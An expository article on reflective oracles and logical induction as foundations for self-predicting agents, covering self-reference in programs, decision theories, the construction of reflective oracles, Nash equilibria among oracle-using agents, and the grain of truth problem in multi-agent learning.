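# Reflective oracles and logical induction as foundations for decisions by agents that predict themselves

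## Why it is hard for an agent to predict itself

Reflective oracles and logical induction are two mathematical constructions for assigning probabilities to what computer programs do, including programs that use those same probabilities to decide what to do next. Both came largely from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in 2015 and 2016. They address an older problem. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about must hold beliefs about its own behaviour, and the obvious ways of forming such beliefs end in infinite loops or contradictions.

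Most textbook theory avoids the difficulty by placing the agent outside its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference between being outside and inside the world with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, using buttons and a screen. He can model the whole game without thinking about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the environment she wants to change. Her choice of action is a fact about that environment, so if she reasons well enough about the environment, she will learn facts about herself.

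An agent that interacts with other agents cannot leave itself out of its model. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the other agents are predicting it, so an accurate model of them has to include their expectations about it. The paper proposes self-prediction, in which the agent assigns probabilities to its own future actions with the same model that it uses for everything else. The difficulty is whether any model can do this consistently.

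### Programs that refer to themselves

To predict itself, a program must be able to refer to itself. A standard technique called quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, lets a program construct its own source code without storing a full copy, which would make it longer than itself. The program consists of a stored string and working code, and the string is the text of the working code. The working code builds a longer text from a line that stores the string, followed by the string again as code. The result is the text of the entire program, which it can print, measure or pass to another routine for analysis.

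The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result in 1938. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* states it for programs that have each been assigned a number. For any computable procedure f that takes a program's number and an ordinary input y, some program with number n computes f(n, y) for every y. A programmer can therefore write any program as if it received its own code as an extra input. If f returns the program number it receives, the resulting program outputs its own description.

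Now suppose that somebody has written a perfect predictor. Call it P. It takes the source code of any program that halts with output 0 or 1, and it always halts and returns that output. Then anyone can write the following program, D:

1. Obtain D's own source code, by quining.
2. Run P on it.
3. Return 1 if P returned 0, and 0 if P returned 1.

Suppose a program P always halts and, given the source code of any program that outputs 0 or 1, correctly predicts which. Let D be a program that runs P on D's own source code and outputs the opposite of P's prediction. D halts because P does. If P returns 1, D outputs 0, and if P returns 0, D outputs 1. P is wrong about D either way, so no such predictor exists. *The Recursion Theorem* (Keller, 2010) uses the same construction to show that no program can decide in general whether another program accepts its input.

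Once P is fixed, D has a definite output that anyone can find by running D, but P is bound to predict it incorrectly. Letting P return a probability does not solve the problem by itself. If D is changed to output 1 when P's probability for a 1 is below one half, and 0 otherwise, D is still deterministic. The true probability of a 1 is therefore either 0 or 1, and P's probability is off by at least one half.

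Some ordinary situations reward an agent for doing the opposite of what somebody predicts, so even a sensible agent can have reason to behave like D.

### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers the case where both players are Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer program, with unlimited time and memory) and each has access to the other's source code. This is possible through quining, a technique for writing programs that can refer to their own source code.

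Both machines are deterministic, so each plays either heads or tails with certainty. Suppose that each also predicts the other correctly. If the first plays heads, the second foresees it and plays tails. But then the first foresees tails and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. The case where the first plays tails fails in the same way, because every outcome has a loser that would have foreseen the loss and switched.

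The natural way to predict a program is to run its code. If two machines try to predict each other this way, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever makes a move. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks. In a 1987 passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, the economist Ken Binmore grants that a machine able to run any other machine's code can predict its opponents, but says it cannot predict them "perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

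*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a simple way to stop the loop. Each program usually simulates its opponent but, with some small probability, makes a default move without simulating anything. If that probability is 1 in 100 and the default move is heads, the nested simulations end after about 100 levels on average. But each simulation returns only one sample of what the opponent might do, drawn with different coin flips from the ones that will determine its actual move. If the first player copies the sampled move and the second reverses it, each plays heads about half the time, and neither predicts the other noticeably better than chance.

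Classical game theory reaches the same fifty-fifty answer more directly. Players can use mixed strategies, which are probabilities over moves, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both to play heads with probability one half. Fallenstein and colleagues object to the special status this gives players. The theorist has to list them explicitly, but in the real world they are physical objects like rocks or clouds, and the agent should find them in its environment like anything else. Wyeth and colleagues add that it is unclear why players who start out uncertain about each other should learn to play any particular equilibrium.

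More computing power does not make perfect prediction possible either. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. A halting oracle answers, for any ordinary program, whether that program ever stops. A machine with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program by checking whether it halts and, if it does, running it. But the opponent in matching pennies now has the oracle as well, and the oracle's answers do not cover machines that use it. No ordinary program can solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the proof also applies to machines equipped with any fixed oracle of this kind. A stronger oracle would cover machines that use the weaker one, but the same proof would then apply to machines that use the stronger one.

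In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) finds the same escalation in learning. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that averages over all programs that might be generating the data, giving shorter programs more weight. No program can compute the method's predictions exactly. A deterministic oracle that makes them computable also enlarges the set of programs the method ought to consider, and the best predictor for this larger set cannot be computed even with the oracle.

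### Grades of computability

Uncomputability comes in degrees. A program can get closer and closer to some numbers that no program can compute. Three terms for this will recur, and their definitions follow Kusum.

A number is *computable* if a program can take any positive margin of error, such as one billionth, and return a fraction within that margin of the number. For example, π is computable.

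A number is *lower semicomputable* if a program can list fractions that never decrease and that converge to it. One example is the probability that a program outputs 1, where the program flips coins and may or may not halt. We can approximate this probability by running the program for n steps on every possible sequence of n flips and recording the share of runs that have ended in a 1. As n grows, this share never decreases, and it converges to the probability. But we can't tell in general how close it is, because a run that is still going after a million steps may yet output a 1.

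A number is *limit-computable* if a program can list fractions that converge to it. The fractions may rise and fall along the way, and there need not be a computable bound on how fast they converge. An example is the probability that the same coin-flipping program outputs 1 given that it halts, assuming it has some chance of halting. This is one lower semicomputable number divided by another. The approximations to both keep rising, so their quotient can rise or fall, and an observer cannot tell how far it is from its limit. The predictions of Solomonoff induction are in general of this sort.

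Ordinary machines can approximate only what is limit-computable. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), approximating anything higher in the computability hierarchy requires some form of halting oracle.

### Probabilities for what a program will do

An agent that cannot compute its own behaviour with certainty might still assign probabilities to it, but the standard theory of probability presents an obstacle here too.

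*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty an observer may have about the output of a computer whose program is known. If the input depends on a coin toss the observer did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, and only looking at the coin will remove it. If the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and the observer has not worked it out, the uncertainty is logical, and thinking is enough to remove it. Uncertainty about what a known deterministic program outputs on a known input is always logical, because "This program outputs 1" is a sentence of logic that is true or false in the same way as a statement about whole numbers.

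Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical facts. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, then every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be as certain of the digit as of the sum. For a deterministic agent that knows its own code and situation, its next action is also a logical fact. The theory therefore requires the agent to give that action probability 1, and all others probability 0, before it has begun to deliberate.

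Zeros are a problem because of how agents usually evaluate actions. The conditional probability of B given A is a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The probability of rolling a six on a fair die, given that the roll is even, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If passing raises the student's utility by 10, studying lowers it by 2, and the chance of passing is 90% with study and 40% without, then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and not studying has 0.4 × 10 = 4.

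The student can do this calculation only because both options have nonzero probability. If an agent is certain that it will not take action A, then P(A) is zero and the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that in a deterministic world, described accurately enough, this happens for every action except the one the agent actually takes. This can cause an agent choosing between $5 and $10 to go wrong, which Demski and Garrabrant call the five-and-ten problem. Below, an "untaken action" is one the agent could take but takes with probability zero or close to it.

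### Two decision theories

Philosophers disagree about what "the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action" ought to mean.

Evidential decision theory uses the conditional probability just defined and chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents who know that they are identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent knows that its copy will make the same choice, so its expected payoff is 2 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends cooperation.

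Causal decision theory treats the action as set from outside and holds fixed everything that the action does not cause. Suppose that a gene causes both a disease and a liking for chewing gum, and that gum itself is harmless. Chewing is evidence of the gene but does not affect it, so chewing is acceptable under causal decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, it may not be. In the dilemma with a copy, the causal agent treats the probability that the copy cooperates as a fixed p. The expected payoff is then 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so the agent defects whatever p is.

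The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours defection in a prisoner's dilemma against one's own copy, arguing that cooperating is a sign of a good outcome but does not help produce one. Soares and Fallenstein think this is plainly wrong for an agent guaranteed to act as its copy does, and Meulemans and colleagues also defend cooperation. For agents that predict themselves, what each theory requires of the agent's beliefs matters at least as much as this old dispute. Evidential decision theory requires conditional probabilities, which are undefined for actions of probability zero. Causal decision theory requires a model of what each action would cause, which someone has to supply. Soares and Fallenstein note that it is far from obvious how to build such a model when the "action" is really the joint behaviour of a great many transistors.

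Both theories need consistent beliefs about what programs do, including the agent's own program, and reflective oracles and logical induction are the two main ways to get them. Reflective oracles answer questions about machines that use the same oracle, and avoid contradiction by answering at random, with suitable odds, when any definite answer would be false. Logical induction lets a computable reasoner improve its probabilities for logical sentences over time without an oracle, much as market prices improve when traders profit from mistakes in them.

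## Reflective oracles and single decisions

A reflective oracle, as Fallenstein and colleagues define it, answers questions about probabilistic oracle machines, which are programs that can flip coins with any rational probability of heads and put yes-or-no questions to the oracle. Each question has the form "Does M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M is a machine, given by its code, and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. M can consult the same oracle while it runs, and can ask about itself.

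Assume for now that M is certain to halt and to output either 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every such M and every p:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1, meaning yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0, meaning no.
- If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random with any odds.

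Each call is independent of all others, even earlier calls with the same question. A list of the probabilities that the answer is 1, one for each question, therefore describes an oracle completely. Below, O(M, p) stands for the answer to the question about M and p.

A program can use these answers to find M's output probability to any desired accuracy. It queries the threshold 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1024. If a threshold equals the probability exactly, the answer is random, but the probability is then an endpoint of the remaining interval either way.

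A program can also imitate M without running it. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Sam Eisenstat, 2017) describes a method that combines the same search with coin flips. After each answer, the program flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the program outputs that answer and stops. Otherwise it asks the next question. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The answers for thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and 9/32 are then 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, which are the first binary digits of 0.3. The program stops at successive digits with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3. It asks two questions on average. Two programs can therefore imitate each other without either running the other, which avoids the infinite loop that arose in matching pennies.

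### The oracle's answer to the contradictory program

The program D from the previous section made every predictor wrong by doing the opposite of what the predictor predicted. Its counterpart here is a machine M that queries the oracle about its own code with p = 1/2, and outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0.

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this question. M then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were greater than 1/2, M would output 1 less than half the time, so a reflective oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty. That would make x zero, a contradiction. If x were less than 1/2, M would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty. That would make x 1, also a contradiction. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question with even odds, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A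 Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. This answer is consistent because M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle may randomise.

The oracle's probability of answering 1 depends on the threshold in the question. If M asks about the threshold 1/3 instead and again outputs the opposite of the answer, the same argument shows that the oracle must answer 1 with probability 2/3, so M outputs 1 with probability 1/3.

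The oracle can answer at random and still be informative about M. If asked whether the contradictory program outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.49, the oracle must answer yes, and for 0.51 it must answer no. The program can therefore estimate its own output probability to any desired accuracy. But Wyeth and colleagues point out that it can never determine the probability exactly, which it would need to do to produce a contradiction. Repeating the question does not help, because a program that asks 101 times and does the opposite of the majority answer also outputs 1 exactly half the time.

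For other programs, more than one way of answering is correct. One example is a machine that asks the oracle whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the answer. If the oracle always answers 1, the machine always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is also correct, as is answering 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is therefore more than one reflective oracle, which becomes important when several agents interact.

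### Why a reflective oracle exists

Finding suitable odds for one program is easy, but a reflective oracle has to answer every question about every machine at once. Each machine's behaviour may depend on the answers to many other questions, including questions about machines that query the oracle about it. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists. They define a way to revise any proposed set and show that the revision leaves at least one set unchanged.

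A proposal consists of two tables. The answer table lists, for each question, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The output table lists, for each machine, a number that is supposed to be its probability of outputting 1. The revision works as follows:

1. To revise the answer for M and p, compare M's entry in the output table with p. If the entry is greater, the new answer is 1. If it is smaller, the new answer is 0. If they are equal, any probability will do.
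2. To revise the output entry for M, look at the next step of M's computation. A machine that is partway through its run counts as a machine in its own right, with its own entry. If the next step is ordinary computation, M takes on the entry of the machine it becomes. If the step is a coin flip, M's entry becomes the average of the entries for the two possible continuations, weighted by the coin's odds. If it is a call to the oracle, the weights come from the answer table. If M halts, its entry is simply its output.

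Suppose a proposal is among its own possible revisions. Then its answers agree with its output table, and the table is right about the machines. We can check the table by following each machine M for T steps. M's entry must be at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most the probability that M does not output 0 within T steps. If M is certain to halt, these bounds converge to M's true probability of outputting 1 as T grows.

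A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that such a proposal exists. The theorem requires the set of proposals to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two proposals is itself a proposal, and compact, roughly meaning that it is bounded and includes its limits. The permitted revisions of each proposal must also form a non-empty, closed and convex set. The theorem further requires that if a sequence of proposals and a matching sequence of permitted revisions both converge, the limit of the revisions is a permitted revision of the limit of the proposals. In a comment on *Multibit reflective oracles* (Benya Fallenstein, 2015), Cole Wyeth adds that this form of the theorem works here because there are only countably many questions.

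The contradictory program shows why the proof needs randomisation. We can plot the probability x that the oracle answers 1 on the horizontal axis, and the answer the rules then require on the vertical axis. The required answer is 1 for x below 1/2 and 0 for x above 1/2. A consistent answer is a point where this graph meets the diagonal, where the two values are equal. A deterministic oracle has no such point, because x = 0 requires the answer 1 and x = 1 requires the answer 0. Randomisation is not enough if the rules still require a definite answer at x = 1/2, because the graph then jumps across the diagonal without touching it. If the rules allow any probability at x = 1/2, the graph includes a vertical line there, which crosses the diagonal at one half.

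The proof doesn't show how to find the oracle, though Leike and colleagues later gave an algorithm whose guesses converge to one. It is hard to avoid using some fixed-point theorem in the proof, because reflective oracles can themselves be used to derive one. Sam Eisenstat uses them to derive Brouwer's fixed-point theorem (every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point where it is). He notes that this is circular as a proof, since the existence of reflective oracles rests on Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's. His derivation uses a program that finds its own probability q of outputting 1 through the oracle, then outputs 1 with probability h(q), for some continuous function h. Because the oracle is right about the program, q must equal h(q). For example, a program could imitate itself twice, by the coin-flipping method above, and output 0 only if both imitations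 output 1. Then q = 1 − q², so q is about 0.618.

### Machines that may not halt

No general procedure can tell which machines halt, so it helps to have a definition that also covers machines that might run forever. Fallenstein and colleagues give a stronger definition in which the oracle must answer 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. For machines that are certain to halt, this is equivalent to the earlier definition.

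Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 for every threshold below 0.3 and 0 for every threshold above 0.5. Between these values, Leike and colleagues let it randomise in any way. The definition in Kusum is stricter. It requires a single crossover value q between 0.3 and 0.5, with the answer 1 below q, 0 above it, and random answers only at q itself. The oracle then treats the machine as if it output 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. If q is 0.4, for instance, the oracle splits the 0.2 probability of running forever equally between the two outputs.

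Under either version, a program that imitates this machine through the oracle always halts, even if the machine does not. Wyeth and colleagues note that the oracle can divide the missing probability differently for two programs that behave identically, because its answers depend on the program's code.

This freedom also keeps a reflective oracle from solving the halting problem. For any program N, there is a machine that runs N and then outputs 1. If N halts, the machine outputs 1 with certainty, so the oracle must answer 1 for p = 1/2. If N never halts, the oracle may answer anything, including 1, so an answer of 1 does not show that N halts.

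No cleverer question about whether N halts would work with every reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues prove this by assuming that some machine, whichever reflective oracle it uses, outputs 1 with probability above one half when N halts and below one half when N doesn't. Asking the oracle about this machine with p = 1/2 would then settle with certainty whether N halts. A program that could do this could compute the answers of a limit-computable reflective oracle to any desired accuracy. Without asking this oracle, the program could work out what it would answer about the program itself, and then deterministically do the opposite. Any answer the oracle gave about the program would be wrong, so the assumed machine cannot exist.

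### Turning a choice into a question

Fallenstein and colleagues use these oracles to build an agent that follows causal decision theory. The agent chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. Its world is a program W, which contains the agent's program A and returns an outcome. W can represent the agent's uncertainty by picking a hypothesis about the world at random before simulating it.

The agent has a second program, W(a), which returns the outcome that would result from setting its action to a. It also has a table that gives each outcome a rational utility between 0 and 1. Both W(0) and W(1) must be certain to halt.

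The agent should choose whichever action has the higher expected utility. It could try to estimate the two expected utilities by running W(0) and W(1) many times, but if the world contains another agent doing the same, neither will finish. The agent therefore asks the oracle. Since the oracle only compares probabilities with thresholds, the comparison between utilities has to take that form. A machine called E does the conversion:

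1. Run W(1) and W(0) once each, and look up the utilities of the outcomes, u(1) and u(0).
2. Output 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, and otherwise output 0.

The difference between the utilities lies between −1 and 1, so the formula always gives a number between 0 and 1. If U(1) and U(0) are the expected utilities of the actions, averaging over the possible outcomes gives

P(E outputs 1) = (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2

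This is greater than 1/2 exactly when U(1) is greater than U(0). The agent's entire program is to ask the oracle about E with p = 1/2 and take the action whose number the oracle returns.

The proof that this maximises expected utility has three cases. If action 1 is better, E outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must answer 1. If action 0 is better, E outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle must answer 0. If the two are equally good, the oracle may answer either way, and either action is optimal. The same three cases show that, conversely, an oracle whose answer to this question always picks a best action follows the rules for a reflective oracle on this question. *Topological truth predicates* (Benya Fallenstein, 2014) had already given the three-case argument for an oracle that compares sentences of set theory. Paul Christiano suggested in a comment that programs would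 be easier for computer scientists to follow, and mentioned a version that he and Jessica Taylor had worked out the year before.

Fallenstein and colleagues give the example of a world that pays $20 if the agent takes action 0 and $15 if it takes action 1. Dividing by 20 gives utilities of 1 and 0.75, so E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. Since this is below one half, the oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the $20.

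The agent needs to ask the oracle only one question to compare two actions, however close they are in utility. If action 1 were better by a millionth of a unit of utility, E would output 1 with probability 0.5000005, and the oracle would still have to answer 1 with certainty. Detecting this difference by running E repeatedly would take on the order of a trillion runs. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the better one with the next, and so on.

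### The agent never conditions on its own action

In the $20 world, the agent takes action 1 with probability zero, so evidential decision theory could not assign that action an expected utility. That problem doesn't arise here, because W(1) is a program that returns $15 when run, whether or not the agent ever takes action 1.

But Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has W(a), rather than getting it from the oracle or working it out from W. They require only that W(a) agree with the world about the action the agent actually takes, which does not constrain what W(a) returns for the other action.

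Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the agent a model in which action 1 pays $15, as it should, but action 0 pays nothing. E now outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 0 + 1)/2 = 0.875, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes action 1. It receives $15, as the model predicted. Because it never takes action 0, it never discovers that action 0 actually pays $20, even though the oracle has answered every question correctly. This is the five-and-ten problem again, caused by the error in the model rather than by a division by zero.

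People can also disagree about which model is right. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. Let action 1 be defection, and divide the payoffs by 3. In a causal model, the copy runs as usual whatever the agent does, so defecting gets the agent 1/3 more than cooperating. E therefore outputs 1 with probability 2/3, and the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1 before scaling.

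Suppose the designer instead writes a W(a) that sets both actions together, because the two programs are the same. Cooperation is then worth 2/3 and defection 1/3, E outputs 1 with probability 1/3, and both copies cooperate and get 2 each. Each model correctly predicts what happens when both copies use it. The oracle works equally well with either model, so it cannot settle the dispute between causal decision theory and its critics. Benya Fallenstein confirmed in a comment that the causal agents defect against each other, and added that this was not meant as a recommendation.

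### Several agents play a Nash equilibrium

The decision rule allows the world to contain several agents, each with its own utilities, its own model of what its actions cause, and its own machine E. Each agent's model sets that agent's action and runs the others' programs unchanged. Quining lets the programs refer to one another in a circle, and this causes no infinite loop because each agent calls the oracle once and stops.

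Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents play a Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions that are best given how the others play. By the three-case argument, the oracle's answer about each agent's E meets this condition, since the agent takes a strictly better action with certainty and randomises only if both actions are equally good. Separate calls to the oracle are independent, so the agents' choices are also independent, as the definition of mixed strategies requires.

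In matching pennies, call the player who wants the coins to match the matcher and the other the switcher. Let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails, with a utility of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Suppose that the matcher plays heads with probability x and the switcher with probability y. Heads wins for the matcher with probability y, and tails with probability 1 − y, so the matcher's machine outputs 1 with probability

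(y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y

The same calculation for the switcher gives 1 − x. The matcher therefore plays heads if y is above one half, and the switcher plays heads if x is below one half.

If y were above one half, the matcher would always play heads, the switcher would always play tails, and y would be zero. If y were below one half, the matcher would always play tails, the switcher would always play heads, and y would be one. So y must be exactly one half. The switcher will randomise only if x is also one half, so both players choose heads half the time. Neither program includes a coin flip, so the randomness comes entirely from the oracle, which has no other consistent way to answer.

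The philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard arrived at a related condition without oracles. An action is ratifiable if it is still the best choice after the agent takes into account the evidence that it will choose that action. In matching pennies against an accurate predictor, playing heads fails this test because it is evidence that the opponent has foreseen heads, while flipping a coin passes. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a reflective oracle's constraints on players as similar to this condition.

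Conversely, for any equilibrium of a game with finitely many players and rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. To construct one, we set the oracle's answer about each agent's E to the probability that the player takes action 1 in the equilibrium. These answers follow the rules because, in equilibrium, players give positive probability only to best actions. We then use the fixed-point argument to fill in the answers to all other questions without changing these.

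jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, calls this a one-to-one correspondence between reflective oracles and Nash equilibria. It is really many-to-one, as Benya Fallenstein had pointed out, because an oracle also answers countless questions that have nothing to do with the game. Two oracles can disagree about those and still produce the same equilibrium.

One can in turn build parts of an oracle from equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues take a finite set of questions about machines that ask the oracle only questions from the same set, and only a limited number of times. They translate this set into a game with one main player for each question. Playing 0 earns the player p, the question's threshold probability, and playing 1 earns, on average, the probability that the machine outputs 1, so the player chooses the answer that a reflective oracle would have to give.

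A machine may query the oracle about itself, which would make a player's payoff depend on that player's own odds. To avoid this, the game includes extra players whose payoffs force them to copy the main players' odds. The contradictory program needs three players: one for the question, one copy, and one whose payoff is higher whenever the copy's odds differ from the original's. Any method for finding Nash equilibria will then find the right odds.

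### Which equilibrium they play

Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, but many games have several. Suppose two agents approach each other on a road, and each chooses left or right. Both get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. If the agents choose right with probabilities x and y, their machines output 1 with probabilities y and x. There are three consistent solutions: both always choose left, both always choose right, or each chooses at random with even odds. With an oracle that gives the third solution, they collide half the time, even though each is doing the best it can given what the other does.

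The definition of a reflective oracle does not favour any of the three. When a commenter asked whether this left bargaining problems to the oracle, Benya Fallenstein replied that the question of which equilibrium the agents play "gets outsourced to the oracle". Wyeth and colleagues likewise describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. This explains how the agents come to expect the same equilibrium, but only by assuming that they all consult the same oracle, and it does not explain why they get that equilibrium rather than another.

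In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) proposes choosing among reflective oracles according to how well the agents do. His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player uses the oracle to cooperate with exactly the probability that the other cooperates. Any probability from 0 to 1 is then consistent, and he wants an oracle that picks 1.

The natural criterion is Pareto optimality, which rules out an oracle if another would make some program better off and none worse off. But applied to all programs, it rules out nothing, because every program has a counterpart with the opposite utility function, and any change that helps one hurts the other. Garrabrant's solution is to ignore programs that the players' programs don't refer to. For example, if a third program gets more utility when the two players defect, but neither player's program refers to it, its utility doesn't count in choosing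 the outcome of their game. *Distributed Cooperation*, an online post that builds on this work, describes a procedure for finding an equilibrium of the kind such an oracle would choose.

A better choice of oracle would let the agents on the road avoid the solution in which they collide, but two of the causal agents in a prisoner's dilemma would both defect under every reflective oracle.

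## Learning agents whose hypotheses include themselves

The agents in the previous section knew the programs of everyone they dealt with. An agent that has to learn how others behave starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each hypothesis it considers, and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. If the other agents are learning too, the true hypothesis describes agents revising their own beliefs about everyone else. The prior must give this hypothesis positive probability, and such priors are hard to find.

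A Bayesian learner predicts with a mixture, which is the average of its hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million, the mixture gives any sequence of events at least a millionth of its true probability. Bad predictions lower the mixture's probability relative to the true one on average, so the learner can't keep making them forever. Meulemans and colleagues give the standard result that the expected prediction error, summed over all time, is at most log(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. This bound is about 20 bits for a weight of one in a million, however long the learner goes on, but there is no bound if the weight is zero.

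### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, see every move, and respond optimally to their beliefs about each other's strategies. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth. But each of those strategies is itself a best response to a prior over the other players' strategies, which are also best responses. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that same class.

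Small solutions exist, for example in the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeated forever. In each round, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A grim-trigger strategy cooperates until some round t and defects from then on. If the opponent defects first, the strategy switches to permanent defection early. The value of t can be infinite, in which case the strategy never defects first.

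Suppose the players consider only grim triggers. Once anyone has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the best reply is to do the same. Until then, a player only has to choose when to defect first. A patient player who is sure that the opponent will defect from round 10 should defect from round 9, to collect 3 instead of 2 in that round. Whatever the player's prior, the best response is either to cooperate until some round and then defect, or to cooperate forever. That is also a grim trigger, so the class contains its own best responses. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

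Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, to the class destroys this property. For example, suppose the lone defector's payoff is raised to 3.5 and each player discounts payoffs by a factor of 0.6 per round. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating is then worth 2 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.36 × 2 + … = 5, and always defecting is worth 3.5 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 5. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 3.5 and 0 in turn, which is worth about 5.47. A player who is nearly sure of facing tit-for-tat should therefore alternate, but no strategy in the class does that.

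We could add the alternating strategy to the class, but the other players would then have to allow for it. That could change their best responses, and the new best responses might also fall outside the class. Meulemans and colleagues call this circular dependency the core of the problem.

A hypothesis class with only one strategy for each player, taken from a Nash equilibrium, has a grain of truth but leaves nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is too large for any prior to give each one positive probability. The computable strategies are a natural class in between, but best responses tend to be harder to compute than the strategies they respond to. For example, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI plans optimally under a Solomonoff-style prior over programs that might be its environment. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include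 a world with a second AIXI in it.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues solved the problem in 2016 with reflective oracles, and Wyeth and colleagues corrected and extended the solution in 2025. In their setting, an environment is a program that takes the history and the agent's latest action and returns a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. A policy is a program that takes the history and returns an action. The class contains every environment and policy that a probabilistic oracle machine can compute with one fixed reflective oracle. If a machine might run forever, the oracle fills in the missing probability, so each machine in an infinite list defines a proper environment or policy. The class includes all computable environments and policies, as well as some that are not computable.

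The solution requires that the class contain both a mixture of all its members and the best response to that mixture.

The mixture is easy if the weights add up to 1 and a program can compute them, as with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Solomonoff's weights, which halve with each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description, are harder. A program can only approximate them from below, and they add up to less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues handle them with a machine Q that asks the oracle about itself. Write m(x) for the probability that a machine M gives to a sequence x, w(M) for M's weight, and Q(x) for the probability that Q gives to x once the oracle has filled in any missing probability. After the sequence x, Q outputs the symbol a with probability

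Σ w(M) m(xa) / Q(x)

where the sum runs over all machines M. Q approximates the numerator from below, and finds Q(x) by asking the oracle about its own code. This is not circular, because Q(x) depends only on symbols that came before a, and Q never simulates itself.

The oracle can add to the probability of a if the total for all symbols falls short of 1, but it cannot take any away. Multiplying by Q(x) therefore gives

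Q(xa) ≥ Σ w(M) m(xa) ≥ w(M) m(xa) for every M

So Q gives every sequence at least w(M) times the probability that M gives it, which is the lower bound that learning requires. Q is itself one of the machines in the list.

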